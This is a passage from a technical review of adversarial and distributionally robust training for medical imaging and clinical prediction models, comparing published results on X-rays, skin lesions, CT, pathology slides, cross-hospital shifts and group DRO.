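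With a single set, the AUC on unaltered images fell significantly for MRI and CT, and the gap was smaller for X-rays. With separate sets, AUC, sensitivity and specificity did not differ significantly from those of ordinary training. The paper concludes that such models are "equivalent to standard models" in diagnostic performance.

The X-ray test was too small to support that conclusion. It used 202 images and counted a difference as significant only at P < 0.001. If 60 of the 202 patients had a disease and the AUC were 0.85, the standard error of the AUC would be about 0.033. The difference in AUC between two networks tested on the same images would have a similar standard error if their errors were moderately correlated. The difference would then have to exceed about three standard errors, or 0.1, to count as significant. A fall from 0.85 to 0.78 would matter to a hospital but could easily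 go undetected.

Han and colleagues also repeated the training with 1% and 10% of the X-rays. For an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and pneumothorax, the network with a single set of layers did about as well with 10% of the data as with all of it, while the network with separate sets kept improving with more data. Pneumonia was an exception, because both kinds of adversarial training gave less accurate and less stable results than ordinary training.

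### Which layers a hospital would use

A batch normalisation layer rescales each internal signal x in two stages:

x′ = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

In a batch normalisation layer, the mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the training images, and the network learns the scale γ and the offset β. Han and colleagues' method uses separate copies of these layers for clean and attacked images but shares all the other weights. The high accuracy on clean images comes from the copy for clean images, and the resistance to attack comes from the copy for attacked images.

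A hospital cannot know which copy an image needs, so each copy has to be judged separately. Xie and Yuille (2019) tested each copy on photographs in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*. The clean copy scored 79.3% on unaltered images, against 78.9% for an ordinary network. The attacked copy scored 38.3% under a 2,000-step PGD attack, against 39.2% for a network trained only on attacked images. Neither figure measures the clean copy's performance under attack.

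Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, measured this on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255.

| Layers used in the test | Unaltered | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single set | 88.1% | 49.8% | 7.0% |
| Separate sets, clean copy | 94.9% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Separate sets, attacked copy | 82.8% | 51.3% | 46.2% |
| Shared γ and β, clean copy of μ and σ | 89.2% | 49.5% | 43.0% |

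The clean copy has almost no robustness, even though the network was trained on attacked images throughout. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that γ and β largely determine robustness at test time. For example, a signal may carry a faint texture that helps on clean images but that an attack can reverse. If γ for that signal is 1 in the clean copy and 0.1 in the attacked copy, switching to the clean copy restores the texture to full strength.

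The last row of the table shows a better compromise, because a single setting keeps most of both properties. This did not hold at the larger limit of ε = 16/255, where clean accuracy was 86.4% but accuracy under AutoAttack was zero.

Han and colleagues therefore did not show that one usable network can be robust and as accurate as an ordinary one. For a hospital that needs one network, their most relevant results are those with a single set of layers. These show a clear loss of accuracy on a few thousand images and a smaller loss on 191,027 images.

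It could also run both copies and send the images they disagree on to a radiologist. An attacker would then have to make both copies give the same wrong answer to go unnoticed. But if the CIFAR-10 figures carried over, the copies would disagree on at least 12% of unaltered images (94.9 − 82.8), giving radiologists many more images to read.

### Better maps, but of which model?

Radiologists rated the saliency maps from Han and colleagues' adversarially trained networks much higher than those from conventionally trained networks. However, even the highest average rating was below 3 out of 5, the score for a definite but partial match between the map and the disease.

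To test whether training on any kind of altered image could explain part of this improvement, Han and colleagues trained two more networks on X-rays with random noise, and one radiologist rated 100 maps from each. The average ratings were 1.14 for weak noise and 1.35 for strong noise, compared with 2.14 for adversarial training. The gap is too large to be chance over 100 images, although the ratings come from a single reader. Training on the worst alterations rather than random ones therefore seems to improve the maps.

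The article does not specify which copy of the layers produced the maps for the network with separate sets. If the map came from the attacked copy and the diagnosis from the clean copy, the map would explain a different calculation from the one that produced the diagnosis. Han and colleagues call it an open question whether the maps make diagnosis more accurate or reliable.

### Five architectures on skin lesions

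Neethunath and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of robust training for five network designs, using 2,637 skin images for training and 660 for testing. They trained the networks against PGD with ε = 2/255 and tested them against attacks with ε = 4/255. They labelled their evaluation "AutoAttack", but ran only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, PGD with cross-entropy loss and Square Attack.

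| Network and training | Clean accuracy (AUC) | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack, two parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 88.9% (0.967) | 65.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, robust | 60.2% (0.452) | 82.7% | 66.2% | 27.9% |
| DenseNet-121, ordinary | 89.6% (0.958) | 47.9% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| DenseNet-121, robust | 70.2% (0.673) | 85.6% | 64.7% | 47.0% |
| MobileNetV2, ordinary | 85.2% (0.938) | 55.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
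| MobileNetV2, robust | 70.2% (0.889) | 66.4% | 19.9% | 0.2% |
| EfficientNet-B2, ordinary | 88.0% (0.954) | 56.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| EfficientNet-B2, robust | 46.5% (0.393) | 80.8% | 46.1% | 7.4% |
| ConvNeXt, ordinary | 87.7% (0.964) | 61.7% | 15.2% | 12.7% |
| ConvNeXt, robust | 82.3% (0.920) | 81.2% | 78.6% | 73.8% |

ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, performed best by a wide margin. Neethunath and colleagues attribute this to its architecture and advise against networks built for mobile devices, such as MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B2.

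The other rows suggest that something went wrong in training. Three robust networks scored higher under FGSM than on unaltered images, as did Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks, and ResNet-50 even did better under PGD. Two of the robust networks had an AUC below 0.5 on unaltered images, so they ranked benign lesions above malignant ones more often than not. They seem to have learned to classify attacked images at the expense of ordinary ones.

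Batch normalisation may be partly responsible. ConvNeXt is the only one of the five designs that does not use it, and Xie and Yuille had found that it can interfere with adversarial training. The comparison cannot separate the effect of batch normalisation from that of the architecture. Each result also comes from a single training run, so it is unknown how much the ranking would change in another run.

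Even ConvNeXt, which fell by 5.5 percentage points, appears to have missed nearly twice as many malignant lesions after robust training. If the test set has the same share of malignant lesions as the whole collection, it contains about 300. The published accuracies and F1 scores then imply that the ordinary ConvNeXt missed about 21 of them and the robust one about 38. For DenseNet-121, the number of missed lesions rose from about 40 to 188.

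These figures also show how common attacks would have to be for robust training to improve overall accuracy. Let p be the share of images that someone has altered. ConvNeXt loses 5.5 points on the unaltered images and gains 61.1 on the altered ones, so it breaks even when

5.5 × (1 − p) = 61.1 × p

This gives p ≈ 0.08, so the ordinary network makes fewer total errors than the robust one when less than about 8% of images are attacked. But the calculation treats all errors as equally bad, and an attacker would choose patients for whom an error would benefit the attacker.

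### A CT network that kept its performance

The most favourable recent result comes from *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026), which studied a network that predicts where a person would see a faint object in a CT scan and how confidently. Technicians can use these predictions to find a low radiation dose at which the object is still visible. The 30,000 images show a plastic test block with cylinders 3 to 7 mm wide, scanned at eight dose settings.

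The main attack, Carlini-Wagner, searches for the smallest change to an image, measured by l2 norm, that alters the network's answer. It succeeded against the original network's confidence score 52% of the time. Training on a mix of clean and newly attacked images cut that rate to 7%, or to 13% when the training also covered attacks on the object's location. The robust network's ability to detect and locate objects did not differ significantly from the original's and stayed close to that of human readers.

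The attack was probably too weak to establish this much robustness. It sets no fixed limit on the size of the alteration, so it should succeed almost every time, yet it failed on nearly half the images even when the network had no defence. A likely cause is that the network gives a single score, which Balli and colleagues had to convert into four classes to run the attack. FGSM almost never succeeded against the robust network below ε = 0.01, but it changed about 60% of answers near ε = 0.1. Balli and colleagues do not report results for PGD or AutoAttack.

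The finding that task performance held up is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on the strength of the attack. But the task may be unusually suited to robust training, because the labels are people's own judgements, which tiny changes to the input do not affect, and one plastic block varies far less than patients do.

Balli and colleagues also retrained the network repeatedly on already generated adversarial images, but this did not make it more robust. The same method had helped slightly in Pal and colleagues' study.

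### When accuracy falls

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues write that adversarial training usually lowers a model's performance on unaltered inputs. How much it drops depends on the data, the size of the adversarial alterations and the network.

Adversarial training with a single set of layers reduced performance most clearly on datasets of a few thousand images, in the MRI and CT experiments of Han and colleagues and in the skin comparison. Even a large dataset may contain few examples of a rare disease. Only 2.4% of CheXpert's images are positive for pneumonia, which would be about 4,600 of the 191,027 that Han and colleagues used. They suggest that this shortage is why adversarial training did badly on pneumonia. But their test set would contain only about five cases at the same rate, so the measured drop in performance is very uncertain.

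When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues doubled ε from 8/255 to 16/255, the clean accuracy of the attacked copy fell from 82.8% to 61.8%. Dong and colleagues found only a slight drop in clean performance in their medical tests, and a smaller ε made the drop smaller still, sometimes at the expense of robustness. Joel and colleagues warn that if ε is too large, a network stops learning and does badly on clean and attacked images alike. With ε at 4/255, Mouton and colleagues saw clean accuracy fall by 2 to 12 percentage points on small medical images. Developers who read that robust training reduces clean accuracy by "almost nothing" should therefore check whether ε was half a grey level or four.

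Rodriguez and colleagues also trained four of their ResNets adversarially. Each cell in the table shows accuracy on unaltered images, then accuracy under PGD attack, with ε = 10 for X-rays, 1 for skin images and 4 for retinal scans. After ordinary training, the same networks' accuracy on unaltered images was about 97% for X-rays and 95% for the other two types.

| Network | Chest X-ray | Skin | Retina |
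|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 94.0%, 82.1% | 88.1%, 82.4% | 78.1%, 47.3% |
| ResNet-20 | 88.3%, 74.1% | 89.6%, 74.5% | 71.0%, 62.6% |
| ResNet-32 | 84.9%, 73.0% | 88.0%, 80.0% | 62.8%, 57.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.9%, 61.1% | 89.6%, 74.9% | 88.7%, 68.0% |

The smallest network did best on X-rays, losing only 3.4 points of clean accuracy, while the largest did best on retinal scans. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the network with the highest clean accuracy after adversarial training will probably be the most robust. That holds for the best networks on X-rays and retinal scans, but on X-rays ResNet-50 had the second-highest clean accuracy and the lowest robust accuracy. They do not report how much the robust networks' results varied across training runs. Their table of ordinary results lists identical clean accuracies, to two decimal places, for the four ResNets on skin and retinal images.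 This looks like a copying error, so the retinal losses are approximate.

Studies on photographs favour deeper networks more consistently. Xie and Yuille found that robust accuracy on ImageNet kept rising as they added layers, up to 638. Han and colleagues offer a possible reason for needing the extra layers. After adversarial training, the first 35 layers of their X-ray network with a single set, about 65% of the total, carried nearly the same information as one another, as if the network had become shallower. The medical results are too inconsistent to support a rule about depth, so a developer should train at least one small and one large network and compare them.

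### Patient records and signals

There is much less evidence about robust training for models that read patient records. Ye and colleagues discuss defences against their attack on diagnosis codes but did not test any. They recommend using transformers and restricting access to the data. Their results give some support to restricting access. Against the most vulnerable heart failure model, the attack succeeded 31.33% of the time when it could reach 40 of a patient's visits and 23.05% when it could reach 20. Halving the number of accessible visits therefore reduced the success rate by only about a quarter.

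The closest results for trained defences come from physiological signals. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021), a review, reports that adversarial training raised both the accuracy and robustness of a seizure prediction model by Hussein and colleagues on two public datasets. Karim and colleagues, also cited in the review, found that even very simple adversarial training made networks more robust on a group of 42 time series datasets, though only three of these contained ECGs. The review warns that adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unaltered data.

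These results may not apply to diagnosis codes, because attacks on them require a search instead of PGD. Under Ye and colleagues' limits, an attacker has roughly 3 trillion ways to make exactly five substitutions in the record of a patient with 20 visits and about 85 codes, if each code has ten possible substitutes. Adversarial training would need an approximate version of that search for every patient at every step. *Adversarial Sample Enhanced Domain Adaptation* (2021) uses adversarial samples with health records, but to adapt a model to a different setting rather than to help it withstand tampering.

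Laboratory values are easier, at least for linear risk scores. The exact formula for the worst margin still works when each test has its own limit εᵢ, and the attacker then subtracts Σ εᵢ|wᵢ|. Suppose a score changes the log-odds of death by 0.05 for each mmol/L of sodium and by 0.8 for each mmol/L of potassium, and the laboratory's errors stay within 1 and 0.1 mmol/L. The largest shift is

0.05 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.13

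This moves a patient's predicted risk from 45% to at most 48%. A developer can train a model against such errors without running an attack and with almost no extra computation, then measure directly how much the training reduces accuracy on clean data.

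## Whether robustness carries over to degraded images and other hospitals

Most hospitals encounter blurred images and unfamiliar scanners far more often than tampered images. Robust training lowers accuracy on clean images, but this loss is easier to justify if the training also helps with these more common problems.

### Degraded images

The most direct medical test comes from Mouton and colleagues. They used five datasets from MedMNIST, a public collection of small, standardised medical images, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. PathMNIST contains colon tissue of nine types, OctMNIST contains cross-sections of the retina, and the other three contain CT slices of organs, chest X-rays and breast ultrasound. On each dataset they trained three networks of the same design:

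- An ordinary network could use every feature in the images.
- A robust network, trained with TRADES at ε = 4/255 and β = 5, had to rely mainly on robust features.
- A third network could learn only from nonrobust features, because they had altered and relabelled its training images in the same way as Ilyas and colleagues.

They tuned all three kinds of network extensively, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the differences. They then tested the networks on MedMNIST-C, which contains the same test images with noise, blur, compression, contrast changes and other corruptions. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of each class's accuracy.

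| Dataset and training | Unaltered | Corrupted | AutoAttack, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% | 0.0% |
| PathMNIST, robust | 76.1% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
| OctMNIST, ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| OctMNIST, robust | 72.6% | 60.9% | 59.0% |

On corrupted images from OctMNIST, which has four classes, the ordinary network did little better than guessing, while the robust one lost only 12 points. The network trained on nonrobust features alone scored well above chance on unaltered images, but on most datasets it fell almost to chance on corrupted ones. Mouton and colleagues conclude that nonrobust features raise accuracy on ordinary test images and lower it on degraded ones.

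PneumoniaMNIST, the chest X-ray dataset, was an exception. The robust network was not the best on its corrupted images, and the network trained only on nonrobust features did well. A feature that an attacker can reverse may therefore still survive ordinary image damage. For example, an attacker could cancel a slight haze over the whole lung with a small change to every pixel, but random noise would average out over the image, leaving the haze detectable.

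Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many images are degraded. On PathMNIST, robust training costs 12.5 points on unaltered images and gains 20.9 on corrupted ones. If p is the share of corrupted images, the two networks are equally accurate when

12.5 × (1 − p) = 20.9 × p

This gives p ≈ 0.37, and the same calculation for OctMNIST gives 0.24. Few radiology departments would accept a quarter of their images being this badly degraded.

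The gain also depends on the severity of the corruptions. On PathMNIST, Zhang and colleagues' ordinary networks kept at least 40% accuracy under every corruption, including motion blur, compared with an average of 24.9% here. Low resolution adds to the uncertainty. In a chest X-ray 35 cm wide and 32 pixels across, each pixel covers about 1.1 cm, so a one-pixel blur is far coarser than any a working X-ray machine would produce. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they used artificial corruptions, small images and a single network design. They also did not train a network on corrupted images, which they say could shrink the advantage of robust features.

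### Why the type of degradation matters

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) offered an explanation for why adversarial training helps with some corruptions and not others. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, in which low frequencies describe gradual changes in brightness, such as the outline of the chest, and high frequencies describe pixel-to-pixel changes, such as fine texture. Noise and blur mostly affect the high frequencies, relative to the content of a typical photograph, whereas fog and altered contrast mostly affect the low ones.

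They tested networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 types of corruption. Besides ordinary and adversarial training, they tried AutoAugment, which applies a learned mixture of image transformations during training. They removed its brightness and contrast steps because the test included those changes.

| Test images | Ordinary | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
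| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 85.4% | 81.4% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 80.5% | 84.9% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | 96.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Yin and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes a network rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones, so it withstands noise better and fog worse. But much of the apparent harm comes from the network's lower accuracy on unaltered images. Altered contrast lowered accuracy by 10 points for the adversarially trained network and 14 for the ordinary one, each compared with its own accuracy on unaltered images. Fog was the only one of the 15 corruptions that caused a larger drop for the adversarially trained network.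 Patients are affected by the final accuracy, though, and the ordinary network was still right more often on images with altered contrast or brightness.

If these results carry over to medicine, adversarial training should help most with electronic noise and compression, and least with differences in exposure, contrast or staining. It might not help with motion blur, the most damaging corruption in Zhang and colleagues' tissue experiments. The size of the change matters as well as its frequency. Raising an image's contrast by 20% around mid-grey changes a pixel value of 200 by about 14 grey levels, well over a limit of four.

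Frequency does not fully explain robustness to image corruption. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, expecting this to help with fog, but accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of the information in a photograph.

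### Training on the changes a hospital expects

AutoAugment had the best average without using any attacks in training, so a medical study of robust training needs to include a comparison with augmentation alone. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues did this with 6,432 chest X-rays, 9,173 mammograms and 3,119 frames from lung ultrasound videos. They compared their method, which trains on attacked and augmented images together, with adversarial training alone, augmentation alone and an earlier combination of the two. They tested all three kinds of image at higher contrast, and ultrasound also at lower contrast, which can occur when the operator presses the probe too hard.

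They measured performance under these changes with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a two-class model that gives every patient a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25.

On X-rays, networks trained without contrast changes, including the adversarially trained ones, were especially sensitive to them. Augmentation alone gave the lowest (best) Brier scores under altered contrast. The combined method also had low scores, and its accuracy under strong attacks was only 3 to 5 points below that of adversarial training alone. On mammograms, adding high-contrast images to the training set gave the best score at high contrast, with the combined method second. On ultrasound, augmentation alone and the earlier combination did better than the new method under altered contrast. The new method withstood attacks much better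 than the earlier combination (above 70% accuracy at the largest ε, compared with about 30%), but it lost some accuracy on clean images.

The combined method is therefore a reasonable choice for a hospital that needs protection from both tampering and contrast changes. For contrast changes alone, augmentation is simpler, often works better and avoids the extra computation of running an attack at every training step.

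Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used the same kind of contrast change in training and testing, so their results do not show that any of the methods would be robust to an unforeseen change. The ultrasound results may also overstate performance. Each video contributed about 16 frames, and if frames from one video ended up in both the training and test sets, the networks were partly tested on patients whose images were used in training.

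### Which features change at a new hospital

Blur and noise mostly damage faint features, but a move to another hospital can affect strong ones too. In the linear example with one strong feature and 100 weak ones, the ordinary classifier scores 76% if either the strong feature or the weak ones lose their signal. This is because either loss halves the classifier's average margin and leaves the noise unchanged.

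A feature that predicts disease at one hospital can also predict its absence at another. Suppose portable X-ray machines leave a visible label on the image, and one hospital uses them for its sickest patients while another uses them for routine checks. A classifier that learned to associate the label with disease at the first hospital will overpredict disease at the second.

| Change at the new hospital | Ordinary | Robust, ε = 0.05 | Robust, ε = 0.15 |
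|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 91% | 84% |
| Weak features lose their signal | 76% | 81% | 84% |
| Weak features reverse | 50% | 66% | 84% |
| Strong feature loses its signal | 76% | 68% | 50% |
| Strong feature reverses | 50% | 34% | 16% |

Even the mild limit of ε = 0.05, which hardly affects clean accuracy, changes the results by 5 to 16 points under each of the four shifts. Corruption tests such as MedMNIST-C mostly resemble the rows in which weak features fail, where robust training has the advantage. They provide little evidence about shifts in a strong feature, such as the bright side markers that helped networks distinguish hospitals in the study by Zech and colleagues.

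Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) analysed this problem in linear regression in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. They separated core features from spurious ones, which predict the outcome in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. Under an l∞ limit, adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features only if they have a larger scale than the core ones, as in the lower rows of the table. Under l1 and l2 limits, it increases this reliance more generally. They also found that a spurious feature can improve adversarial robustness as long as it stays predictive. High robust accuracy at the hospital that supplied the training data may therefore come partly from a side marker too bright for an attacker to hide.

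### Natural shifts in photographs

Photographs provide the largest body of evidence on natural shifts, meaning differences between separately collected sets of unmodified images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 networks for classifying ImageNet photographs. Networks with higher clean accuracy usually do better on new data too, so they used two measures to isolate the effect of a robustness method:

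- Effective robustness is a network's accuracy on the new data minus the accuracy that ordinary networks with the same clean accuracy typically reach there.
- Relative robustness is the network's accuracy on the new data minus that of the same network without the robustness method.

Suppose an ordinary network scores 90% on the original data and 76% on the new data, and its robust version scores 80% and 75%. If ordinary networks with 80% clean accuracy typically reach 67% on the new data, the robust version scores 8 points more than expected (an effective robustness of +8) but 1 point less than the ordinary network (a relative robustness of −1). A hospital would therefore still do slightly better with the ordinary network.

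Taori and colleagues found that resistance to artificial changes poorly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Adversarially trained networks did show effective robustness when scored on their worst answer in each short run of nearly identical video frames, averaging 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. Their relative robustness was still negative on average, at −8.5 and −0.7 points, because the training had lowered their accuracy so much to begin with. The closest medical parallel to these runs of frames is a set of repeat scans of the same patient.

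One exception was an adversarially trained network that had a relative robustness of +5.7 points on a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only method that helped across several natural shifts, but its gains were small and inconsistent.

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*. They trained networks on images from several sources, with ε = 2/255, and tested them on a source left out of training. On all four photograph benchmarks, PGD training reduced clean accuracy on the unseen source by 5 to 17 points, always a larger loss than on the training sources. TRADES usually did even worse. These results contradict the hope that robust features are generally the ones that transfer.

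Resistance to attack carried over in part. On a benchmark that mixes photographs with drawings and paintings, accuracy under AutoAttack was 76% on the training sources and 57% on the unseen one. On photographs of wild animals taken by fixed cameras at different sites, it fell from 53% to 4%. Of the four benchmarks, that one may be the closest to a change of scanner, because each camera has its own background and lighting. Robust accuracy measured elsewhere may therefore not hold for a hospital's own images.

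### Tests at other hospitals

Few medical imaging studies test models on outside data at all. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues cite an analysis of 516 published studies, fewer than 6% of which included such a test. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, reports that some models lost up to 24% of their specificity on outside data, which would mean many more false alarms among healthy patients.

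Han and colleagues ran the largest outside test of adversarially trained medical networks described here. They trained on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays from Stanford, and tested on 22,433 X-rays of 6,187 patients from the US National Institutes of Health. The adversarially trained network with separate batch normalisation layers for clean and attacked images performed about as well overall as the ordinary network, but was slightly worse at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lung tissue and partial lung collapse. The adversarially trained network with a single set of layers did worse than the one with separate sets.

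This test is much more informative than the internal one, which used 202 images. If 2.5% of the outside images show a given finding and the AUC is 0.85, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.01, a third of the figure calculated earlier for the internal test. The enlarged heart result is notable because the network with separate layers had been the best of the three at that task on the Stanford images. Han and colleagues suggest that the results were weaker because pixel brightness is distributed differently in the two collections and because robust learning needs more data.

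The network's accuracy on ordinary scans comes from its clean copy of the layers, which probably has little resistance to attack, so the near tie does not show that robustness helps at a new hospital. The single-set network is the better test of whether robust features transfer, and it was less accurate than the network trained in the ordinary way.

Results in pathology are similar. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a public US cancer archive to identify subtypes of kidney and stomach cancer, then tested them on 249 kidney patients from Aachen and 249 stomach patients from Bern. The table gives the AUC on unaltered slides and under PGD with ε = 0.0015, which is about 0.4 of a grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

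| Task and network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney, ResNet | 0.960, 0.429 | 0.954, 0.932 |
| Kidney, vision transformer | 0.958, 0.827 | 0.938, 0.906 |
| Stomach, ResNet | 0.782, 0.000 | 0.754, 0.595 |

For the stomach task, adversarial training also lowered the transformer's AUC on unaltered slides, from 0.768 to 0.737. All four robust networks were slightly less accurate than their ordinary versions at an outside hospital, though some of these differences are within the variation between training runs. Protection from very small attacks carried over, especially for kidney cancer. Without a matching test on patients from the original archive, it is impossible to tell whether robust training changed how much accuracy the networks lost when moved to the outside hospital.

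Alhamoud and colleagues also tested a medical task with a real-world shift in the data. They report that training on both attacked and clean images made resistance to attack carry over much better to the shifted data, but barely changed accuracy on clean images.

*The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) reports that adding simple Gaussian noise to the training images did not improve networks' performance on images from other scanners.

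These studies all used stored images. None was a prospective trial, in which clinicians use a model on new patients and researchers record whether it improves the clinicians' decisions.

### Using hospital differences as the perturbation set

If small pixel changes do not resemble the differences between hospitals, a developer can attack the model with changes that do. Two studies from 2026 tried this on Camelyon17, a set of lymph node slides from five hospitals used for tumour detection. Both improved accuracy on unaltered slides from unseen hospitals.

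In *PhaseAT*, Sharshar, Hanif and colleagues (2026) treat an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). They argue that scanner differences mostly change the amplitudes, while the phases hold the layout of the tissue. At each training step, their attack shifts the phases within a fixed limit and leaves the amplitudes unchanged. They trained on four hospitals and tested on a fifth, leaving out each of the five in turn. Average accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.7%. On retinal photographs from four collections, the same method raised it from 51.8% to 58.1%.

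Random phase shifts within the same limit reached 81.9%, so about half of the gain on Camelyon17 did not require a worst-case search. Attacking the amplitudes instead brought no improvement. This is surprising if the differences between scanners lie in the amplitudes, and it leaves unclear why the method works. The method was also fragile. Without a step that concentrates the changes on the most influential frequencies, accuracy fell to 56.5%, far below that of ordinary training.

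Pre-training had a larger effect than the phase attack. An ordinary network pre-trained on ImageNet averaged 90.7% accuracy, and adding the attack raised this only to 91.7%. Accuracy rose from 82.6% to 88.8% at one hospital but fell from 92.6% to 86.9% at another. A developer who already uses a pre-trained network should therefore expect a small average gain and check each hospital separately.

Hong (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees*, based the perturbation set on the chemistry of the slides. Pathologists colour tissue with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin, and laboratories differ in the shades and amounts they use. The light reaching the camera at each pixel follows the Beer–Lambert law:

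I = I₀ · exp(−W · h)

I₀ is the light before it enters the tissue, W describes the colours of the two dyes, and h gives the amount of each. The attack searches for the changes to W and h that most increase the network's loss, then converts the result back into an image for training. Hong used 1,000 training images to set limits on these changes, which allowed the dye colours to rotate by up to 20.2° and the amounts to change by up to 98.7%.

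| Training method | Accuracy at the unseen hospital |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% ± 11.3 |
| Worst-case changes to colour, contrast and sharpness | 56.4% ± 7.1 |
| Random stain changes, weak | 80.4% ± 6.6 |
| Random stain changes, strong | 88.4% ± 7.3 |
| Worst-case stain changes | 93.9% ± 1.6 |

Which image changes were used in training mattered more than whether they were worst-case. Worst-case changes to general image properties gave a lower average than ordinary training, while random changes to the stain gave gains of up to 24.5 points. The further gain of 5.5 points from the worst-case search is less certain, because it is only about 1.6 standard errors if the ± values are standard deviations over the five training runs. But the worst-case method was much more consistent between runs, which matters because a hospital will install the model from only one run. Hong tested on a single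 unseen hospital and did not include a pre-trained network.

Hong also claims at least 95% confidence that each stain measurement from a new hospital will fall within the limits. The calculation assumes that the 1,000 images are independent samples from the same source as the new hospital's images, but the 1,000 came from only three hospitals. More images from those three would not show how much a fourth might differ. Even if the new hospital is no more unusual than the others, there is a one in four chance that its staining is the most extreme of the four.

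## Robust optimisation across patient groups, hospitals and years

Distributionally robust optimisation leaves each patient's data as recorded and looks for the worst population, by changing how much each group of patients counts.

### Minimising the largest group loss

The developer first sorts the training patients into groups, for example by hospital, age or year. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, take the worst case over every population that mixes these groups in some proportion. If L_g(θ) is the average loss in group g and q_g is that group's share of the population, the objective is

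min over θ of max over q of Σ q_g · L_g(θ)

The shares are at least 0 and add up to 1. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest member, so the worst population consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. The objective therefore simplifies to

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

This method is called group DRO. The earlier linear example, with one strong feature and 100 weak ones, shows how it differs from adversarial training. Here the strong feature is the label from portable X-ray machines, which indicates disease at hospital A and no disease at hospital B. Hospital A supplies 90% of the training patients. The linear classifier with the best average accuracy uses the label and scores 91% at A and 64% at B. The one with the best accuracy at whichever hospital it does worse at ignores the label and scores 84% at both. Adversarial training with ε = 0.15 would produce a classifier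 that uses the label and scores only 16% at B.

Group DRO requires a group label for each training patient but not for future patients. Some methods for training across several hospitals still use the older kind of worst case, in which the inputs are altered. In *Adversarial Robust Federated Learning for Secure Mortality Risk Prediction*, a 2026 article on intensive care records, each hospital trains against altered versions of its own patients' data.

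### Reweighting the groups

Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm alternates between updating the group weights and updating the network. In a simple version that treats all groups at once, the program multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then takes an ordinary training step in which each patient's gradient counts in proportion to the group's weight. With three hospitals and η = 0.5, one update looks like this:

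| Hospital | Old weight | Loss | exp(0.5 × loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.30 | 1.162 | 0.289 |
| B | 0.333 | 0.50 | 1.284 | 0.320 |
| C | 0.333 | 0.90 | 1.568 | 0.391 |

The next training step gives the most weight to hospital C's loss. If that loss falls below the others, C's weight shrinks again. If the losses never change, C has 84% of the weight after ten updates, and the network learns little from the other two hospitals. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) describes how the weight can collapse onto one hard group in this way when datasets are small. One of the groups in its data, women with squamous cell carcinoma, had only five training scans. The paper adds a penalty that pulls the weights back towards equality.

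Group DRO added less than 5% to the running time in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, but it fails if the network memorises the training data. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so reweighting the groups has almost no effect. They showed this by training a network to recognise hair colour in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, of which only 1,387 showed blond men. Ordinary training and group DRO both fitted the training photographs almost perfectly, and both had 41.1% accuracy on the worst group in the test set. A much stronger penalty on large network weights prevented memorisation. Group DRO then reached 86.7% on the worst group, while ordinary training fell to 37.8%.

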